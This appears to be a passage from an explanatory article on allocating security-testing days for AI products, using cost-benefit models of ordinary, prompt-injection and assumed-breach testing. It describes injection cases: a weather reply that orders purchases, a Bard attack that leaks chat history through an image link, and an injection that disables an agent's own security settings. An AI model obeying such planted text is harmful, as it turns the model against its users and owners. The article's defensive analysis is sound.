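Buyers often want a test for reasons that have little to do with which attack would harm them most. Schellman says that when asked about their goals, most people first answer that someone has requested a penetration test report. If a customer only wants to see a report, a short test satisfies the request as well as a long one. Schellman advises buyers to identify the worst outcome if someone exploited their AI, and to have testers try to cause it within the agreed scope.

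The scope also depends on who runs the model. Schellman notes that a company which rents a model from an established provider can leave server security to the provider. The company still has to protect its access keys, check how the application displays the model's output, and monitor use in case somebody runs up a large bill. A company that hosts its own model also has to restrict access to it, and one that trains a model has to check the training data and whether the model leaks it. Much of this is ordinary security work that an "AI test" could easily leave out.

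Outside rules, such as the payment card industry's standard or MHCLG's demand for a yearly penetration test, can determine how testing time is divided before anyone considers the risk. They guarantee some days for ordinary flaws, but testers don't have to spend any time on the model unless the rules or the buyer require it. Schellman suggests combining an AI test with certification under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, to reassure customers. Schellman sells such tests, so it benefits if customers come to expect them.

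The lack of expertise that delays repairs to AI products must also limit testing. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 36% of respondents said demand for generative AI had outpaced their security team's ability to manage it. A manager with three web testers and no one who can write a prompt injection will probably schedule web tests, regardless of where the risk is greater. She can hire outsiders to test the model, but someone on her staff still has to understand their report.

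AI tools are changing how long it takes to test for ordinary software flaws. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update of March 2026 and 966 in September's, and links the rise to AI models that find flaws. AI is much less reliable at fixing them. Researchers at the password company 1Password found that about half of the AI-written patches they examined left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Time saved in finding flaws may therefore go into checking the patches.

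Bounties also take more work to run than they used to. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty for the rest of the year, because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had announced the end of their bounty in January. Under Anthropic's rules, staff can close unproven reports from scanners or AI tools.

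Reading invalid reports can take a lot of staff time. If a company gets 200 reports a month and each takes 20 minutes to read, staff spend more than eight working days a month reading them. If ten of the reports are valid, that is nearly seven hours of reading for each real flaw before anyone starts to fix it. A small company could spend more time reading reports than on a whole penetration test.

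Tools for testing models can send thousands of prompts overnight, so this kind of testing is cheap and produces impressive totals. But the experiments with PIPETTE suggested that thousands of attempts may be variations on a few tricks. Help Net Security reports that security teams have become less enthusiastic about leaving whole tests to AI.

Publicity influences both the people who approve budgets and the people who look for flaws. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 72% of respondents named attacks related to generative AI as a top risk, more than any other risk. The share was 76% among security leaders and 68% among practitioners and managers. Those attacks probably include criminals' use of AI against ordinary systems, which testing an AI product does not prevent. When asked which problems with AI applications concerned them most, 46% chose disclosure of sensitive information and only 30% chose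 prompt injection. A worried leader may therefore buy "AI testing" without asking for much work on prompt injection.

Companies can also use money and publicity to direct outsiders' attention for a short time. At a live hacking event in 2025, Microsoft paid a bonus on top of the usual reward for serious prompt injection flaws. The bonus applied only during the event, so bug hunters had less reason to work on injection afterwards, even though the products were no safer.

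## Working out a division for a particular product

An owner who is free to divide testing time by risk can move days from one kind of testing to another until one more day would cut expected loss by the same amount whichever kind it went to. If the next day on the refund tool would save $6,000 and the next day on the login page $2,000, moving a day from the login page to the refund tool gains about $4,000. The gain shrinks with each day moved because testers tend to find the easiest and worst problems early, and eventually moving another day gains nothing.

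### The economics behind the rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. They describe the set by the chance *t* that somebody attacks it, the chance *v* that an attack succeeds (its vulnerability) and the loss λ if one does. With no further spending, the expected loss is *v* × *t* × λ. Spending *m* dollars lowers the vulnerability from *v* to some smaller number *S*(*m*), so the firm's net gain is

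[*v* − *S*(*m*)] × *t*λ − *m*.

The net benefit of security testing, which is the reduction in expected loss minus the spending, is largest when one more dollar of spending cuts the expected loss by one dollar. A team with a fixed number of testing days can't choose the total, but it can apply the same reasoning to each day by using it for whichever kind of testing would cut the expected loss more.

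The model rests on several assumptions. The firm is risk-neutral, so a certain loss of $1,000 is as bad to it as a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000. It decides once, and it faces a single threat whose likelihood it can't change. Each dollar spent makes the information safer, but by less than the dollar before, and starting has no fixed cost. The possible loss is not catastrophic. Testing an AI product breaks most of these assumptions to some degree. For example, testers may need a day to set up accounts, and attackers respond to what the owner has fixed.

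Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, for the two families of curve they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets their conditions but calls for almost 50%, and by relaxing one technical condition he got close to 100%. He adds that there is no reason to think any of these curves describes a real system. The 37% limit is therefore a poor guide to the size of a budget, but the rule about the next day doesn't depend on it.

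Another of their results, which matters more for prompt injection, is that on one of their curves spending has less and less effect as vulnerability approaches 100%. With a potential loss of $400,000 and their example productivity, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, each dollar reduces the risk too little. This may be true of an agent that will follow instructions in a stranger's email after enough tries. Its expected loss is large, but a day of training the model to refuse barely reduces it. The owner should therefore decide based on how much a day of work reduces the loss, not on how large the loss is.

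*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary appliance maker that divides its money among 20 kinds of database in steps of $1 million. A database worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach gets $3 million, and one of the same value with a 20% chance gets $4 million. The example assumes that spending reduces risk much faster for the more exposed database, so spending more than $3 million on it would gain little. *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that there is "no absolute procedure" for finding out how fast spending reduces risk.

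### Twenty days on two products

Suppose a team has 20 days, and let *x* be the days it spends on ordinary flaws and *y* the days it spends attempting prompt injections. The expected loss that remains, in thousands of dollars a year, is

*A* × e^(−0.15*x*) + *B* × e^(−0.03*y*).

*A* is the expected yearly loss from ordinary flaws if nobody tests, and *B* is the expected yearly loss from injection. At these rates, a day on ordinary flaws removes about 14% of the remaining ordinary loss, and a day on injection removes about 3% of the remaining injection loss. All the numbers are invented. The rates differ because developers can usually repair an ordinary flaw for good, whereas an attacker can reword a blocked injection. A "day" includes the repairs that follow testing, because an unfixed finding prevents no loss.

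For a chatbot without tools, let *A* be 100 and *B* be 10. The first day on injection would save 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, or $300. The twentieth day on ordinary flaws still saves more than $700, so all 20 days go to ordinary flaws and the remaining loss is about $15,000. A day on injection would save more than another day on ordinary flaws only after 26 days on ordinary flaws.

For an agent that reads email from outsiders and can move money, let *A* be 100 and *B* be 300. The calculation has three steps:

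1. One more day on ordinary flaws saves 0.15 × 100 × e^(−0.15*x*), and one more day on injection saves 0.03 × 300 × e^(−0.03*y*).
2. Setting these equal gives 15e^(−0.15*x*) = 9e^(−0.03*y*), where *y* = 20 − *x*.
3. Taking logarithms gives 0.18*x* = 0.6 + ln(15/9) ≈ 1.11, so *x* is about 6 and *y* about 14.

The remaining loss is about $238,000, of which injection accounts for $198,000. Splitting the time evenly, ten days each, would leave about $245,000, so the more precise split saves only about $7,000. Neither plan reduces the injection loss much, because even 14 days at 3% a day makes slow progress.

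### Assumed-breach testing as a third use of time

Testers can also skip trying to fool the model. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) advises owners to treat the model as a possible attacker and deny it access to anything they wouldn't give one. OWASP's 2026 advice is similar, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Brauchler works for NCC Group, which sells security tests.

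An assumed-breach test checks whether the owner has followed this advice. The tester calls the agent's tools directly, as a hijacked model would, and tries to pay a stranger or read another customer's file. The repairs are mostly changes to permissions, which developers can check as they would any other ordinary repair, so the example gives these tests the same rate as ordinary testing, 0.15 a day. If the team spends *z* days on them, the remaining loss is

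*A* × e^(−0.15*x*) + *B* × e^(−0.03*y* − 0.15*z*).

The best plan for the agent becomes about 6 days on ordinary flaws, 14 on assumed-breach testing and none on injection attempts. It leaves about $77,000, a third of the earlier figure. The chatbot's plan would gain only about two days of assumed-breach testing, which saves less than $1,000.

The rule can also be used to decide when to stop testing. If a tester costs $1,500 a day, the chatbot's owner should stop after about 15 days, because another day would save less than it costs. The agent's owner should continue for about 38 days, at a cost of $57,000.

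The plan gives injection attempts no time because they reduce the same loss as assumed-breach testing, and a day of assumed-breach testing always removes five times as much of it. With this formula, whichever kind of work has the higher rate gets all the time spent on that loss. The table shows how the agent's plan changes when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Ordinary flaws | Injection attempts | Assumed-breach | Remaining loss ($000) |
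|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days | 0 | 14 | 77 |
| Assumed-breach rate falls to 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 114 |
| Assumed-breach rate falls to 0.02 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 238 |
| Injection rate rises to 0.20 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 57 |
| Only five days of permissions to check | 10 | 5 | 5 | 144 |
| Two thirds of injection loss uses access the agent needs | 6 | 9 | 5 | 229 |

The last row gives the most realistic reason to test injection, because tighter permissions can't stop a fooled assistant from misusing access it needs. In the example, the plan includes injection attempts once about 40% of the injection loss comes from such misuse.

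Assumed-breach testing could also deserve a lower rate because people undo the repairs, which makes them worth much less. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's detailed permission lists apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. They warn that users may loosen the lists or make mistakes that an audit won't catch.

Owners can raise the rate by telling testers more about the product. Brauchler recommends giving them the system prompt, the architecture documents and a list of everything that feeds the model or receives its output, because testers lose more time without this information on AI products than on ordinary ones. He also thinks testers should settle some questions by interviewing the system's designers, since a few attacks take too much work for a short test. In the example, if withholding those documents lowered the rate of the agent's testers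 from 0.15 to 0.10, it would cost the owner about $37,000.

### Four questions about the product

Nobody knows *A*, *B* or the rates for a real product, but its owner can judge whether each is high or low by answering four questions.

**Does it read content from outsiders?** If nobody outside the company can put text in front of the model, *B* is small. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) argued that an owner can trust a model only as much as the least trustworthy thing it reads. His example is an assistant that can buy products and check the weather. When the user asks for a forecast, the weather service returns one along with an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. Owners often overlook sources like this because they think of them as data, so the list of outside content should include web pages, shared documents, product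 reviews and replies from other companies' software.

**What can it change or send?** The answer sets the size of *B*. Brauchler suggests a grid with everything the model reads along one side and everywhere its output goes along the other. The grid for the shop's assistant might look like this.

| Output goes to | Customer's own message | Product reviews | Emails from strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
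| Reply on the screen | She misleads only herself | A reviewer misleads other shoppers | A stranger misleads staff |
| Refund tool | She talks her way into a refund | A reviewer triggers refunds on other accounts | A stranger triggers refunds |
| Outgoing email | She sends spam in the shop's name | A reviewer obtains other shoppers' details | A stranger obtains customers' details |

Each cell that describes a serious loss is a case for an assumed-breach test. Some outputs are easy to miss. Brauchler describes an attack on Google's Bard chatbot in which instructions in a malicious document made the model display an image from the attacker's site, with the chat history in the image's address. Loading the image sent the conversation to the attacker, although the user had only asked Bard to read something. Van Tuyl adds that most teams underestimate how much access such systems accumulate, so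 the owner should check the permissions on the accounts and tokens themselves, not in the design document.

**Who sees its logs?** If nobody does, the owner can't treat a lack of incidents as evidence that *B* is low, because the number of recorded incidents first has to be divided by the chance of detecting one. Log review also affects how much testing can wait until after launch. A team that reads the agent's logs every morning can stop a bad pattern of refunds within a day. Without that review, testing before launch has to find more.

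**Recent testing of the access controls lowers *A*.** If the agent's owner had paid for ten days of ordinary testing just before these 20 days, *A* would have fallen from 100 to about 22, and the best plan would put only about one day into ordinary flaws and 19 into assumed-breach testing. The effect wears off with each release, so a two-year-old test of a product that changes weekly has almost no effect on *A*.

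### An order of work for three products

How many days each kind of testing gets is a separate question from which comes first. In the agent example, the first day of assumed-breach testing saves about three times as much as the first day on ordinary flaws, and assumed-breach testing remains the better use of a day for about seven days. Testing of every product should still start with a few hours of scanning for open databases, default passwords and outdated components. The smooth curves in the example understate the value of those hours, because researchers have found some of the worst exposures in minutes.

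The table uses the example's rates for three products, with a little time set aside in each for injection attempts. The *B* of 100 for the middle product is invented.

| Product | Ordinary flaws | Assumed-breach | Injection attempts | Remaining loss ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without tools | 17 days | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Staff assistant that searches private documents | 10 | 9 | 1 | 47 |
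| Agent that reads outside email and moves money | 6 | 12 | 2 | 87 |

**A public chatbot without tools.** Testers first confirm that the chatbot has no tools or private data, since developers may have connected a document store or left a customer's record in the prompt. Next they check what an attacker could steal without using the chatbot: stored conversations, the API key billed for the model, and the administrators' login. Then they check whether the web page cleans the model's replies before displaying them, and whether one visitor can run up a large bill. They finish with the single day of prompt injection attempts. An owner who worries mainly that the chatbot will embarrass the company would need to pay separately to have that tested, because *B* doesn't include it.

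**A staff assistant that searches private documents.** Testers first find out whose permissions the search uses. If the assistant logs in with one powerful account, any employee may be able to get the payroll by asking for it. To check, testers log in as two people with different rights and compare what the assistant can fetch for each. Brauchler recommends tying every tool call to the user's own session in ordinary code that the model cannot influence. Testers next check links, images and anything else that could send private text to outsiders, as in the Bard case. They then test the document store and the login system for ordinary flaws. The day of injection attempts should use a document that an outsider could plausibly get into the collection, such as a CV or a supplier's invoice.

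**An agent that reads outside email and moves money.** The work starts before anyone tests:

1. The designers set limits in code on how much the agent can pay, how often and to whom. They also consider withdrawing the payment tool whenever the agent has just read an outsider's text, which Brauchler calls dynamic capability shifting.
2. Testers spend half a day scanning for ordinary flaws that are easy to find.
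3. For about a week, they act as the hijacked agent. They try to pay a new account, split one large payment into many small ones and forward the mailbox. They also try to change the agent's own settings, because Eykholt and colleagues think an injection could make OpenClaw switch off its own security features.
4. They alternate between ordinary flaws and the remaining permissions, whichever seems to be yielding more.
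5. After the repairs, they spend two days writing injections for this particular agent, and watch what its users do when it asks them to confirm a payment.

Brauchler warns that the question on the screen in step 5 may not match the action behind it, so a user can approve a "friend request" that is really a transfer of funds. If the model writes the question, an attacker can control what it says. The tester should check that the payment code builds the question from the actual amount and recipient.

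### When the numbers are guesses

Anyone who uses the formula has to guess at least *A*, *B* and three rates, and Gordon and Loeb say there is no simple way to find the probabilities even in their simpler model. A precise-looking plan made from guesses could be worse than an experienced tester's judgement, because people trust the plan more.

The plan still works fairly well if the owner misjudges the size of the loss. If *B* is really 100, the best split is 10 and 10, and using the 6 and 14 split instead costs about $8,000. If *B* is really 900, the best split is about 3 and 17, and the mistake costs about $17,000 on a remaining loss of $134,000. Mistakes about which kind of testing works are much more expensive. An owner who gave those 14 days to injection attempts, wrongly believing they worked as fast as assumed-breach testing, would have a remaining loss of $238,000 instead of $77,000.

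So a useful sensitivity check is to redo the plan with each guess much higher and much lower, and see how many days each kind of testing gets in every version. Across that range of *B*, ordinary flaws always get at least 3 days and assumed-breach testing at least 10. The owner can commit those 13 days immediately and hold the other 7 until the testers have findings to report.

### When attackers move

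The formula treats *A* and *B* as fixed, but a thief who can't get into the database may try the assistant instead. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a similar shift in British bank card fraud. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had predicted the fall but not how fast criminals would adapt.

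In their model of this pattern, the attacker always takes the cheapest profitable route, and the defender is unsure which one that is. If the defender has only one chance to choose defences and is very uncertain, the best choice is to buy none, and the attacker succeeds in every round. If the defender can respond after each round, the best choice at the same level of uncertainty is to buy seven defences at the start and add others as attacks reveal the weak points. The attacker then succeeds in about 16% of rounds.

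That is a good argument for holding days back, but it depends on the defender noticing the attacks and being able to survive them. An injection that goes unnoticed reveals no weak point. In the example, each successful attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. A company that doesn't log what its agent reads should do more of its testing before launch than this model implies.

Because attackers shift, it also makes sense to set a minimum share for each kind of testing, so that no route goes unexamined. For the chatbot, moving one of its 20 testing days from ordinary flaws to injection raises the expected loss by only about $500. An owner should probably also spend more in total than is optimal in a model with a fixed threat. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that when the attacker also chooses the level of effort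 that suits him best, the defender's best spending is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure.

The plan with assumed-breach testing handles this problem better because it leaves losses of about $39,000 on each route, so a thief gains little by switching. Under the plan that uses injection attempts instead, the model route is still worth five times as much to a thief as the ordinary one.

### Losses too large to average

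Planning by average loss gives little weight to a very unlikely disaster. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody uses the agent to empty an account of $20 million. That raises *B* by $20,000, from 300 to 320, and changes the best plan by less than two hours of testing, yet the loss could close the company. Gordon and Loeb exclude such cases because a firm facing ruin would rather pay to avoid the gamble than treat it as an average.

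The owner handles these cases outside the formula by listing any single action that could ruin the company, preventing it with a limit in code, and having a tester confirm the limit before the testing days are divided. A daily cap of $10,000 on the agent's payments turns a $20 million risk into an ordinary one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by the Australian Cyber Security Centre jointly with agencies in four other countries, similarly tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by TinyFish (2026). A payment that staff can cancel for 24 hours is safer than an instant one, even if the same injections work on both.

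Some losses can't be capped this way. Nobody can recall customers' medical records once a stranger has copied them, so the only way to limit the loss is to keep the agent from reading more than a few records at a time.

### Testing in order to learn

If injection attempts get no days, the owner will never find out whether 0.03 was right. The model might have an easy fix that nobody has tried, such as a filter that the developers forgot to switch on. *The Days Before Zero Day (2016)* treats security work before release partly as a way for defenders to become less uncertain about where a system is weak, so a test has value beyond the flaws it finds.

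In the example, if the true rate is 0.03, two days of injection attempts confirm it but raise the agent's remaining loss from $77,000 to about $87,000. If the rate is 0.3, the owner can drop assumed-breach testing, spend about 11 days in all on injection and 9 on ordinary flaws, and finish with a remaining loss of about $37,000. The two days are therefore worthwhile if the chance of the higher rate is at least one in five. They may be worthwhile at a lower chance, because the owner can use the result again on the next release.

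Two days of testing are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3 from one of 0.03, since the first would cut the injection loss by about 45% in that time and the second by only 6%. They aren't enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.05. They also don't show that the agent is safe, because even a long run of failed attacks only puts an upper limit on the success rate of the attacks the tester tried.

Ordinary testing gives a rough estimate of the rate without any extra tests. If the formula is right and the flaws are about equally serious, the number found per day should fall at the same rate as the loss. Suppose testers find eight serious flaws in the first two days and four in the next two. The rate is ln(8/4) ÷ 2, or about 0.35 a day, more than twice the guess. The four days would then have removed about 75% of the ordinary loss, rather than the 45% the plan assumed. With counts this small, the estimate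 could easily be wrong by half, but it is better evidence than the guess.

Launching in stages lets the owner learn while less is at stake. The joint guidance recommends starting agents on lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The shop's agent could spend its first month drafting refunds for staff to approve, which would give testers a record of its mistakes before it pays anyone. The owner should then redo the plan with the new figures, and again whenever the agent gains a tool or starts reading a new source. Giving it access to every customer's account could multiply *B*, even if the model's instructions stayed the same.
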